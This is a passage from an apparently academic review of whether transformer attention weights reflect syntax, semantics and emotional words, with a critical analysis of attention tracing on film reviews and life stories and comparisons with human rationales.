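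The best-aligned of the 144 heads attends to the previous token regardless of what that token is, and its alignment score of 0.42 equals the base rate for neighbouring tokens. Vig and Belinkov detected this with a second measure, attention variability, which records how much a head's weights change from one sentence to another on a scale from 0 to 1. The head's attention variability was only 0.004.

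The results on parts of speech are harder to explain by position. One head in the tenth layer gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% over all heads, and 13 of 16 parts of speech had a head that gave them more than twice the average share. But a part of speech is a property of a single word, so a preference for nouns does not show that a head tracks how words relate.

### Single relations in BERT

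Better evidence for grammar came from testing one relation at a time. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of the 144 heads in BERT's base version on annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the related word. They compared these predictions with the best fixed offset for each relation, such as always choosing the next word.

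| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | *the*, *film* | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | *film*, *loved* | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | *was*, *filmed* | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | *in*, *films* | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | *bad*, *film* | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifier and noun | *film*, *critic* | 70.4 | 70.2 |
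| Subject and verb | *critic*, *loved* | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Position cannot explain the result for direct objects, since the best fixed offset is right less than half as often as the head. For adjectives, which matter more in film reviews, the best head is only seven points more accurate than always guessing the next word. No head does well on all relations. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached the same conclusion about BERT and RoBERTa. They found heads that specialized in some relations, but none that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Fine-tuning BERT on a grammar task or an inference task made no substantial difference.

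Clark and colleagues also combined the heads by training a small classifier to predict each word's governor from all 144 weights in both directions, which reached a UAS of 61. When they used pretrained word embeddings to let the importance of each head vary with the two words involved, the score rose to 77. The same classifier scored only 30 with the attention weights of a BERT whose layers had random parameters, so training had put grammatical information into the weights. However, a network given the word embeddings and the distances between words, but no attention weights, scored 58, so the score of 77 depends on the embeddings as well as the attention. The classifier also learned how to combine the heads from annotated trees, and the experiment gives no evidence that BERT combines them in the same way.

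Papers often cite Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) for the claim that attention encodes syntax. Wu and colleagues, for instance, list it among studies of attention scores. But the probe is a classifier trained to recover distances in the dependency tree from BERT's hidden states, the vectors at each position, and it does not use the attention weights. It scored 80 on an undirected version of UAS, close to the 77 that Clark and colleagues' attention-based probe scored on UAS. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the hidden states hold little syntax beyond what the attention maps contain, though they warned that the two scores are not directly comparable. A grammatical distinction in the hidden states could also come from the embeddings or the feed-forward layers, so the probe's success does not by itself establish anything about attention weights.

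### Three senses of "semantic"

Claims that attention is "semantic" are harder to compare, because researchers use the word for at least three things. One is word meaning, such as the valence that makes *dull* unpleasant in any context. Another is how the parts of a sentence relate, such as who did what to whom, or that *not* applies to *dull* in *It's definitely not dull*. A third is relevance to the task, which means that a word bears on the label.

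In sentiment analysis, word meaning and task relevance are easy to confuse because emotional words often decide the label. But a glowing review of a thriller may call the villain *cruel*, a strongly negative word that has little bearing on the verdict. Wu and colleagues compared LAT scores with people's ratings of emotional words. They describe the result as task-relevant semantics, but the comparison tests word meaning and cannot alone distinguish it from task relevance.

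The findings on grammar support this project less than they seem to, because Clark and colleagues found links between pairs of positions within single heads. LAT gives each word a single score, which does not preserve such links. If some head linked *dull* to *not*, the score of *not* might rise, but nobody could tell from the scores which word *not* applied to.

Raganato and Tiedemann reported that lower layers learn more about syntax and higher layers more about semantics. They based this on a separate experiment, in which they froze each encoder and trained a small network to label words from its output. In the English–German model, accuracy on parts of speech peaked at 93.18% in the third layer and fell to 87.83% in the sixth. Accuracy on semantic tags, which classify words by their meaning in context, rose from 84.05% in the first layer to 85.91% in the fifth. These results don't settle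 what attention heads show about meaning, because the experiment tested word meaning in hidden states rather than attention weights, and the gain in semantic accuracy was under two points.

Letarte, Paradis and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Self-Attention for Sentiment Analysis*, compared a text classifier that used attention between words with one that had none. Attention improved sentiment classification by around 2% but did not improve topic classification. They also found that interactions between neighbouring words were important for extracting sentiment. The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because *not* can reverse the sentiment of *dull* but leaves the topic of a review unchanged. These results are evidence that attention helps with sentiment classification, but they don't show which weights explain a given prediction.

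In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, including SST-2, and checked whether any head gave more attention than before to negation words such as *not* and *never*. They reported such heads only for a question-answering task, and even there the weights were negligible compared with those on BERT's classification and separator tokens. However, their measure adds up the attention a word receives from every position, so it would give a low score to a head in which only *dull* attended to *not*, even though a sentiment model would need that link.

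### Heads that match relations of meaning

A single attention head can do well on coreference, a relation of meaning in which two expressions refer to the same thing. In Clark and colleagues' test, one BERT head picked out an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time. A simple rule-based system was right 69% of the time, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word 52%, and choosing the nearest mention 27%. The head did well on descriptive phrases, and Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because it can match synonyms.

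Kovaleva and colleagues tested who-did-what-to-whom relations more directly. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences annotated with situations and the roles in them, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a sale. To rule out heads that only attend to neighbouring tokens, they kept only sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. They also dropped long sentences and long role phrases, which left 473 examples. For each head, they took the highest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged these weights across the sentences.

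Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209. In *He was becoming agitated*, for example, both gave a high weight to *he* at the position of *agitated*. Kovaleva and colleagues called this limited evidence, but it may be weaker than that. Their criterion was that the two averages exceeded the 99th percentile for all heads. If the percentile refers to the 144 averages, one or two heads must exceed it by definition. They also did not compare the results with unrelated words the same distance apart, which would have shown whether the two heads respond to roles or to something else.

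Work on generative models has looked beyond attention weights to how heads change the model's predictions. Induction heads, for example, do a simple kind of copying. If a text contains *a nice* and later reaches *a* again, an induction head attends to *nice* and makes the model more likely to produce it next. Building on this idea, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to one word and promote a different, related one. Such a head might attend to *pen* and raise the probability of *nice*, which modifies it, or of *writing*, which is what a pen is for.

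To test whether a head links a pair of related words, the researchers first check that it gives the first word more than 2.2 times the weight of any other token. They then convert the content that the head passes on into probabilities over the vocabulary and select the earlier tokens with above-average probability. The relation index is the related word's share of the total amount by which these probabilities exceed the average. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, the highest indexes for subjects and objects were close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 when an arbitrary token replaced the related word. Each of seven relations between entities, including *part of* and *used for*, had 5 to 15 heads.

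For those seven relations, Ren and colleagues replaced the entities with single capital letters and removed the most frequent function words. That largely separates relations from word meaning, since a letter has no valence, but it also makes the text unlike ordinary English. As printed, the formula for the index computes the promoted words from the vector at the attending position, but the content a head passes on comes mainly from the position it attends to. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the index does not measure what attending to *pen* contributes.

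If these heads work as described, they are also evidence against reading attention weights as highlights of the words that matter. A chart of attention would wrongly mark *pen*, which gets the weight, instead of *nice*, where the effect is.

### Chance matches and head pruning

The more heads a model has, the more likely it is that one will match a grammatical relation by chance. If each of 144 heads had a 1% chance of passing a test of fit with a relation, and the heads were independent, at least one would pass 76% of the time. Clark and colleagues report the best head for each of 15 relations, which makes 2,160 combinations of head and relation before counting the two directions of attention. Sampling error cannot produce a gap as large as 86.8 against 40.0 on a big set of sentences, but it could easily produce the best noun-modifier head's 0.2-point lead over the baseline. Selecting examples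 by eye makes the problem worse. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns that published attention charts often show cherry-picked examples and are not definitive evidence.

Even if the match is genuine, the model may not use the head. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this for their two frame heads by making all the attention weights in a head equal, so that the head passed on a plain average of the value vectors. Disabling either head this way did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks, and they concluded that the fine-tuned models did not rely on this information. Disabling some other heads improved results, by up to 1.2 percentage points on a paraphrase task.

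Redundancy between heads, which Kadem and Zheng describe, could explain the null result. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both might do a lot of damage. Kovaleva and colleagues report disabling each frame head on its own, so the other may have compensated.

Pruning studies remove many heads at once. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig set the output of individual BERT heads to zero and measured the loss in accuracy on several tasks. By Kadem and Zheng's account, most of the 144 heads contributed very little. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head of a translation model a learnable switch and trained the model to use as few heads as possible. Removing many of the heads did little harm to the translations. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, adds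 that the heads left after pruning still capture dependency relations.

Kadem and Zheng draw a stronger conclusion, that the heads with the highest average attention were often dispensable while less prominent ones were critical. But the softmax gives all heads the same average weight on a given sentence, so the comparison must mean how sharply a head concentrates its attention, or on which tokens. Read that way, it fits Vig and Belinkov's finding that some GPT-2 heads put over 97% of their attention on the first token, a strong pattern that probably contributes little to the model's output.

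Accounts of the translation study also conflict. Kadem and Zheng place heads that attend to adjacent words among the least important. Clark and colleagues write that the surviving heads tended to be those with identified functions, which they say include attention to particular positions. The subtitle of Voita and colleagues' study, *Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned*, supports the second account. If that account is right, inspection finds many of the heads that matter in translation, even though it cannot show in advance which of the matching heads the model needs.

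Clark and colleagues wanted to know what a model has learned, which is a more modest aim than explaining its predictions. For that purpose, a head that tracks direct objects is an important finding even if some later task never uses it. To help explain a sentiment label, the head would also have to affect that label.

Researchers can test whether the heads they have identified affect a model's predictions by removing them and, as a control, removing the same number of other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before. Removing the same number of random non-induction heads had little or no effect.

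In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed attention heads to study how models handle word meaning. They distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or expressions, and found that tasks such as translating single words depend on the second kind. With the token-copying heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word, so the meaning still reached the output by another route. These experiments concern copying and translation, but the same design would suit a sentiment model. One could remove the heads that link *not* to the word it negates, remove the same number of random heads for comparison, and see whether the model's label for *It's definitely not dull* changes.

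## Whether traced attention falls on emotional words

Wu and colleagues traced attention down to the input words of two trained models. On average, the words with the highest scores were also ones that people rate as very pleasant or very unpleasant, but the tendency was weak. A word's emotional strength accounts for about 2% of the variation in attention between words in film reviews and 5.5% in spoken life stories, as calculated from the reported figures.

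### Film reviews and life stories

The two tasks, classifying reviews into five classes (SST-5) and predicting valence over time in the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset (SEND), differ in form but should depend on much the same vocabulary. Ong, Wu and colleagues compiled SEND in *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019). It has 193 video clips, averaging 2 minutes 15 seconds, in which 49 speakers describe important events in their lives, such as getting a puppy as a surprise present, an injury or a death in the family.

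About 20 observers watched each clip and moved a slider between very negative (−1) and very positive (+1) to show how they thought the speaker felt while telling the story. The computer recorded the slider's position every half second. The final label is a weighted average that gives more weight to observers whose ratings follow the group's more closely.

Wu and colleagues used only the transcripts. They split each one into five-second windows of about 13 tokens and ran the transformer encoder on every window. A recurrent network then carried information from window to window and predicted each window's valence. LAT traces attention within a window, so its scores leave out whatever the recurrent network adds from earlier in the story.

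The measure of success is the concordance correlation coefficient, which compares the predicted series X with the observers' series Y:

$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2}$$

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each series. The coefficient is 1 when the two series agree perfectly. The last term in the denominator penalises a constant error. For example, if both series have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the prediction follows every rise and fall but is always 0.3 too high, the coefficient is 0.67.

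The model's coefficient averaged .54 on the 39 test clips, compared with .50 for people. This gap of .04 is smaller than the standard error of the model's average, which is about .06 because the coefficient varied a lot between clips (standard deviation .36). The human figure comes from comparing single observers with the weighted average of the others, and a single person's slider movements are noisy. Both points give reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' description of the result as better than average human performance. The result still shows that the model learned something about valence from words alone, which the attention test presupposes.

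### The lexicon and the U-shaped prediction

An emotion lexicon lists words with ratings of their emotional meaning. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, produced one of the largest by paying people online to rate lemmas, the base forms listed in a dictionary. About 20 people rated each lemma for valence. Each list had roughly 350 words and began with ten that spanned the scale from *jail* to *free*. Raters reported their first reaction to each word on a nine-point scale, which runs from 1 (most unhappy) to 9 (happiest) in the published version. The valence ratings have a split-half reliability of .914, so different groups of raters give a word a similar average.

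Since LAT scores carry no sign, both *awful* and *wonderful* should score high if attention tracks emotional meaning, and neutral words should score low. Plotted against valence, the scores should form a U. Wu and colleagues tested this with a quadratic regression:

$$A_w=b_0+b_1\,\text{Val}_w+b_2\,\text{Val}_w^2+\varepsilon$$

A_w is the attention score of word w, averaged over all its occurrences in the test set, Val_w is its rating in the lexicon, and ε is the part of the score that the curve does not explain. A positive b₂ makes the curve bend upwards at both ends. The same regression, run on gradient sensitivity (computed from squared derivatives), tested whether a different measure of importance would give the same shape.

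| | SST-5 | SEND |
|---|---|---|
| Words in both test set and lexicon | 2,335 | 660 |
| b₂ for attention (standard error) | 0.283 (0.040) | 0.242 (0.039) |
| t | 7.04 | 6.21 |
| Share of variance, calculated from t | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| p value of the curve for gradient scores | .19 | .28 |
| Correlation of attention with gradient scores | .80 | .37 |

Both attention curves are statistically significant (p < .001). The top of the ranking also looks right, with high average scores for words such as *sorry*, *painful* and *unsatisfying* in the reviews and *congratulations*, *freaking* and *comfortable* in the stories. Very common words, such as articles, scored low.

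A positive b₂ shows only that the curve bends upwards. The position of its lowest point depends on b₁, which Wu and colleagues do not report. With a large b₁, attention could simply rise with valence, slowly at first and then faster, and unpleasant words would get no extra attention. Their evidence that both unpleasant and pleasant words get extra attention is the scatterplot, in which they saw a clear U for both tasks.

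### The size of the effect

Wu and colleagues give no effect size for the curve, but it follows from the t value and the degrees of freedom (df), which are the number of words minus the three fitted coefficients:

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+\text{df}}$$

This gives 49.6 / (49.6 + 2,332), or 2.1%, for SST-5 and 38.6 / (38.6 + 657), or 5.5%, for SEND. These are the shares of the variance in average attention that the quadratic term accounts for once the linear term is in the model, so nearly all the variation in attention between words has other sources.

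The coefficients are large because of how the regression scaled valence. According to a footnote, it used R's *poly* function, which replaces valence and its square with two uncorrelated columns and scales each so that its squared entries add up to 1. The 0.283 is therefore not a change per squared point of valence. If it were, it would raise the score of a word four points from the bottom of the curve by 4.5, although no score can exceed 1. A typical entry in the quadratic column is 1 divided by the square root of the number of words, so the curve typically moves a word's score by 0.283/√2,335, or about 0.006, in the reviews and by about 0.009 in the stories. With this scaling, the standard error of b₂ is also the typical distance between a word's score and the curve, about 0.04 in both datasets.

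Part of that scatter is noise. A word that occurs once in the test set has an average based on one sentence, but the regression gives it the same weight as a word that occurs fifty times. This noise weakens the measured relationship, so the true link between valence and a word's long-run average attention may be stronger than the measured 2%. Restricting the analysis to frequent words, or giving them more weight, would test this.

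For each head, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of traced attention that fell on very negative words, using only windows with at least one such word, and did the same for very positive words. In the SEND model, very negative words had a lexicon rating below 3.5 and very positive words a rating of at least 6.5. For SST-5, they used the treebank raters' labels for single words. All the heads gave strongly emotional words more attention than an even spread would. Head 4 of the SEND model gave 24% to very negative words, while the model's other heads averaged about 15%.

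They present this as some evidence that heads specialise, and note that the pattern is specific to the one model they trained. It is also the most striking of 32 values (eight heads, two kinds of words and two tasks). "Head 4" is a chain of six heads that LAT joins by number.

### Short sentences and rare words

The scores add up to 1 within each sentence or window, so the average score is 1 divided by the number of tokens. The average is 0.053 in a sentence of 19 tokens and 0.059 in one of 17. Having two fewer tokens raises a word's expected score by 0.006, which is as much as the valence curve typically changes a word's score in the reviews. In the stories, removing one or two tokens from an average window changes the expected score by as much as the curve does.

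If emotional words tend to occur in shorter texts, a U-shape could thus arise without any head giving them more weight than other words in the same text. This could easily happen, since reviewers may put a blunt verdict in a few words but need longer sentences to summarise a plot. Similarly, a speaker who pauses before a painful detail produces a five-second window with few tokens. Wu and colleagues do not report the average length of the texts in which each word occurs, so the size of this effect is unknown. Multiplying every score by the number of tokens in its text would make the average score 1 in every text and largely remove the effect.

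Sentence length is less of a problem for the analysis of heads, because it would also affect the even spread used for comparison. But an even spread includes attention to *the*, *of* and punctuation marks, so a head that attended more to nouns, verbs and adjectives than to function words would exceed this baseline regardless of valence. The regression avoids that problem, since the lexicon consists almost entirely of content words. Each analysis partly makes up for the other's weakness, but neither compares emotional words with neutral content words in the same sentence, which would deal with both problems.

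Other properties of words could also produce the curve. Warriner and colleagues found that very pleasant and very unpleasant words are more arousing than neutral ones, so attention may follow a word's intensity instead of its valence. This difference matters little for explaining sentiment, because intense words are often relevant. Word frequency is a bigger problem, because frequent words were rated as happier, with a correlation of .18, and rare words have noisier averages and less stable embeddings. A regression that included frequency, arousal and part of speech would show how much of the 2% is due to valence.

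### What an average per word cannot show

Suppose that *good* receives a score of 0.30 in each of nine reviews that praise a film. In a tenth review, *not good* decides the verdict, and the model gives most of its attention to *not* and only 0.05 to *good*. The average for *good* is then 0.275, close to the 0.30 it would be if the model ignored *not* and gave *good* 0.30 in the tenth review too. The valence rating of *good* is the same in all ten reviews, so the regression could not distinguish a model that handles negation from one that does not. A lexicon of content words also excludes negators, so the test does not measure how much attention *not* receives.

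In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scores each word's contribution to a particular class, to a recurrent network trained on SST-5. For the class "very negative", *not* or *n't* counted towards the class before a positive word such as *good* or *funny*, and against it before a negative word such as *waste* or *horrible*. Averaging over the whole test set would partly cancel these contributions, even though each is appropriate in an explanation of its own sentence.

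In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object to checking word relevances against the scores of a model that ignores word order, or against phrases that people have annotated out of context. These standards can't take context into account as the network can, so a mismatch may reflect the network's better use of context. An emotion lexicon has the same limitation, so it is better suited to testing whether attention favours a class of words than to judging the explanation of any one review.

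### The comparison with gradients

The results for gradient scores were very different from those for attention. Their p values, converted in the same way, correspond to less than 0.1% of the variance in SST-5 and about 0.2% in SEND, so the two sets of results do not just fall narrowly on either side of the significance threshold. Wu and colleagues conclude that looking at attention alone may be somewhat useful.

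Their baseline, however, was weak for this purpose, since a word can contribute a lot to the output without having a high sensitivity. Arras and colleagues had already ranked SST-5 words by squared sensitivity in 2017, using a recurrent network trained on that dataset. The ten words with the highest sensitivity for "very positive" included *broken-down*, *wall*, *lackadaisical*, *soldier* and *mournfully*. LRP's top ten for the same class included *funnier*, *charm*, *gorgeous* and *excellent*, and its bottom ten included *forgettable*, *shame* and *nonsense*. The network therefore relied on emotional words, which LRP detected and squared sensitivity largely missed.

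The 2019 comparison by Arras and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained small recurrent networks to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, a task in which the right explanation is known. Gradient × input recovered the two numbers perfectly. Plain squared gradients did so poorly that the paper leaves their results out.

Gradient × input would have been a fairer comparison, provided its absolute values were used. Its scores are signed, so for the positive class they should rise with valence, from *awful* to *wonderful*, while their absolute values should form the U. Wu and Ong included both gradient × input and LRP when they studied attention again in 2021, this time with BERT and with word deletion instead of a lexicon.

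Attention and gradient scores have a correlation of .80 in the reviews, although only one of them follows valence. This is possible if valence explains 2% of the variation in that measure, since the two can still agree closely on the other 98%. Both may partly reflect sentence length. A word in a short sentence gets a larger share of the attention, and it probably also has more influence on the output because there are fewer other words. A high correlation that arises this way would not mean that the two methods pick out the same words within a sentence.

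Wu and colleagues also suggest that the attention weights may encode meaning independently of the feed-forward and residual parts. LAT leaves those parts out when it traces attention, but they still affect the weights, because from the second layer up the model computes every query and key from vectors that have passed through both. The result shows that the weights carry some information about emotional words, but not which part of the network it came from.

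### The missing untrained model

A comparison with an untrained network would help settle that. Both models start from GloVe embeddings, which are computed beforehand from which words occur near each other in large collections of text. These vectors already hold information about meaning, so even an encoder with random query and key matrices might give different amounts of attention to different kinds of words, and a slight U could appear before any training on sentiment.

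Two controls would help test whether learning the task drew attention to emotional words. One is to run LAT on the same architecture with random parameters. The other is to train the model on shuffled labels, so that it sees the same sentences but has nothing to learn about sentiment. Arras and colleagues mention randomising the parameters and the data as established ways to check that an explanation depends on the model and on what it learned. In work on grammar, Clark and colleagues had compared trained attention with that of a BERT with random layers. Wu and colleagues did not compare their regression with any such model, so their result does not show that learning the task drew attention to emotional words.

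Comparing a result with a random baseline helps show whether it could be due to chance. The more recent *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's hidden states that separates pleasant from unpleasant material. In an image model, positions along this direction correlated at .636 with people's valence ratings of 11,811 pictures, while random directions reached at most .112, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper adds that a direction that predicts sentiment may only correlate with it, without producing the model's behaviour. The same caution applies to attention scores that agree with a lexicon.

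### A recurrent model on the same stories

Nguyen, Wu and Ong, who also developed LAT, asked a similar question about a simpler kind of attention in *Attention Uncovers Task-Relevant Semantics in Emotional Narrative Understanding* (2021). They built a recurrent model for SEND that reads each five-second window, gives every word in it one attention weight, and passes the weighted sum to a second recurrent network. The model has only one layer of attention, so its weights don't need tracing. They tried six sets of word embeddings, and the best, from BERT, gave a concordance of .65.

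With all six, adjectives received the most attention on average, and nouns and verbs also ranked high. Random weights were about equal for all parts of speech. The higher attention to adjectives fits the LAT result, since *sad* and *happy* are adjectives, but it may also explain part of the U. If adjectives have more extreme valence ratings than nouns, a model that gives words more attention only because they are adjectives will also appear to favour emotional words.

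The evidence on word meaning comes mostly from word clouds and one annotated story. The clouds include only words that occur at least five times in the test set, which reduces noise from rare words. The most attended words included *sick*, *blessed*, *crying* and *positive*, but also *summer*. Nguyen and colleagues did not run a lexicon regression on this model and refer to the LAT study for that. The two papers have the same authors and use the same SEND test set, which has only ten speakers, so the second is not an independent replication.

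Unlike the others, the model that used GPT-2's embeddings gave its highest weights to words with little emotional meaning, and its concordance was only .40. Nguyen and colleagues link these results and limit their main claim to models that reach human-level performance. Their own results make this condition doubtful. The model that used embeddings from ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, had an even lower concordance of .38, yet they report no such failure in its word cloud. Poor performance alone therefore does not explain why the GPT-2 model gave its highest weights to unemotional words.

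### Words that people perceive as carrying a style

Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, built human word scores from people's reactions to whole texts, whereas a lexicon records reactions to isolated words. Three workers judged each of 500 texts for a given style, such as politeness, sentiment or joy, and highlighted the words that led to their judgement. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT for each style and scored its words with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the derivatives of the output as the input moves gradually from a blank to the actual text. This method doesn't use attention weights, so the study is a useful reference point for how well any explanation of such a model matches human judgement.

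Over the vocabulary, the two sets of scores correlated at .273 for sentiment and .288 for joy, the styles with the best agreement. These correlations correspond to 7% and 8% of the variance. They cannot be compared directly with the 2% and 5.5% for LAT, because these scores can be positive or negative and the human standard is different, but they suggest that a weak match with human word scores is normal and not specific to attention. Agreement between the workers themselves also averaged only 27.7% on which words showed a style, compared with 73.2% on whether a text had the style at all.

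BERT and people both picked *lovely*, *delightful* and *excited*. Only BERT picked words like *movies*, *documentary* and *baseball* as signs of joy, which Hayati and colleagues trace mostly to biases in the training data. If the model does use *baseball*, a faithful explanation must highlight it, but doing so would lower the explanation's score against a lexicon.

The researchers also built a simple classifier that assigned a style to any text containing at least one word from a list. For most styles, the words people had highlighted worked better than BERT's, but BERT's words worked better for negative sentiment. Some of BERT's apparent errors by human standards were therefore useful for the task, and the researchers say they do not regard BERT as wrong where it differs from people.

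Researchers can also train models directly to agree with people about which words matter. *StyLEx* (2022) uses human word annotations to train a model that identifies stylistic words. Its scores for sentiment words correlated at about .61 with people's highlights, and this higher figure shows that training can improve plausibility. *StyLEx* also compares its top words with expert-made lexicons, though it notes that these may come from a different domain than the texts.

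### Lexicons and valence in recent models

Lexicons are also limited when a text conveys emotion through events. If a speaker said that the doctor came out and would not look at anyone, most listeners would understand at once, though none of the words has an extreme rating. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides 480 test texts that avoid emotion words, including emotional scenes and neutral counterparts. VADER, a program that adds up lexicon ratings, still scored the two groups differently. None of the 441 strongly rated words in the texts named an emotion, and those VADER responded to included *death*, *died*, *withdrawal* and *violations*. It also responded to *error* and *block* in neutral technical passages. A strong valence rating can therefore reflect a text's subject as easily as its feeling, so attention that follows the ratings may be following the subject.

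Attention seems to vary with emotional tone. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) summarises a language model's attention patterns over whole passages and trains a separate classifier to predict each passage's emotion from these summaries alone. The classifier was right 86% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was .75 when each emotion counted equally, so it probably did better on common emotions than on rare ones. The summaries describe the overall shape of attention, such as how it spreads over a passage, which could differ between angry and sad texts even if the emotional words received no extra weight.

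*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracts emotion vectors, directions in the hidden states that correspond to particular emotions, from two open models. The vectors correlated with valence at .83 in Gemma-4-E4B and .76 in Apertus-8B. Gemma encodes valence in its early layers, while Apertus builds it up gradually into the late layers. If a model already represents valence at each position, that information can reach the output without the attention weights singling out emotional words, because evenly spread attention also passes it on.

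## Whether attention agrees with human rationales and eye movements

An emotion lexicon rates words in isolation, so it can't show that *not* matters in *It's definitely not dull*. Researchers can avoid this limitation by collecting data from people who read the whole text. Some ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label, called a rationale, and others record how long readers look at each word. On sentiment text, the highest correlation between a large pretrained model's attention and reading times is about 0.6, for attention flow, which is slightly lower than the correlation for word frequency alone.

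### How annotators mark rationales

Instructions to annotators differ, which affects what counts as a correct explanation. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of SST sentences. For one set of 263, about eight online workers per sentence chose a sentiment and selected the parts of the text that supported their choice. Brandl and Eberle then dropped the workers who had chosen the wrong sentiment, averaged the remaining selections and applied a threshold of one half. For the other set of 250, two annotators with linguistic training received the correct label in advance and marked the evidence for it.

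Human rationales for longer texts may leave out some of the evidence. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, collects datasets with human rationales, including one of 2,000 film reviews. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) explain in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that the film review annotators were not told to mark all the evidence. The reviews average 774 words, and the rationales cover about 11% of them. Unmarked words may therefore support the verdict as well as marked ones do, but an explanation still loses points for highlighting them.

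Carton and colleagues also derived rationales for SST from the treebank's existing phrase ratings. Their rule counts a phrase as evidence if its sentiment is stronger than that of every smaller phrase inside it. Suppose raters gave *dull* a score of −1 and *not dull* a score of +0.5. The longer phrase has the weaker sentiment, so the rule would not count *not dull* as evidence, even though the favourable reading depends on it.

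### Scoring the overlap

Annotators label each word 0 or 1 to make a rationale, whereas attention weights are fractions that sum to 1 across the words. In the following example, an annotator has marked two of the five words in *the plot is never dull*.

| | *the* | *plot* | *is* | *never* | *dull* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

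Token F1 requires a cut-off that turns the shares into a selection. It combines precision P, the proportion of selected words that the annotator marked, with recall R, the proportion of marked words that the method selected:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The two words with the highest shares are *dull* and *plot*. Only one is in the rationale, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With the top three words, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 rises to 0.8. The score depends heavily on the cut-off.

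Average precision avoids the cut-off by going down the ranking and noting the precision at each marked word:

$$AP=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{word } k \text{ is marked}}P_k$$

M is the number of marked words, and P_k is the precision among the top k words. Here *dull* comes first, with a precision of 1, and *never* comes third, with a precision of 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A random order of these five words would already score 0.59 on average, because the annotator marked two of them.

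Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

When the two words with the most attention are selected, attention and the annotator agree on *dull*, *the* and *is*, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.6. Two random selections of this size would agree on 52% of the words on average, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.17, while F1 for the same selection is 0.5.

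Unlike the lexicon regression, average precision uses only the ranking of words within a text, so LAT's softmax and sentence length cannot distort it.

### Comparisons with rationales

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020), Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues compared the words people highlighted as important in Yelp reviews with the attention of recurrent networks. According to Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, the two were very similar when the network processed the text in both directions but differed significantly when it processed the text in only one.

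Network design may explain part of this difference. In a left-to-right network, only the last states can contain information from the whole review, so training may shift attention towards them wherever the words that convey the sentiment occur. The last states have less of an advantage in a bidirectional network, where every state can contain that information.

The most systematic comparison of explanation methods with human rationales leaves out attention, so it cannot show whether attention does better or worse than gradient-based methods. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested versions of six methods on BERT, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, using three tasks (film reviews, tweets labelled for sentiment, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). Gradient-based methods did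 best overall across tasks and models, but this ranking combines agreement with human rationales and four other properties, including faithfulness.

Any later test of attention can use these results as reference values. The following figures are average precision for BERT. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

| Method | Tweets | Film reviews |
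|---|---|---|
| Random order | .573 | .079 |
| Leave-one-out | .710 | .091 |
| LIME | .745 | .127 |
| Gradient × input, average of components | .620 | .118 |
| Gradient × input, vector length | .774 | .193 |

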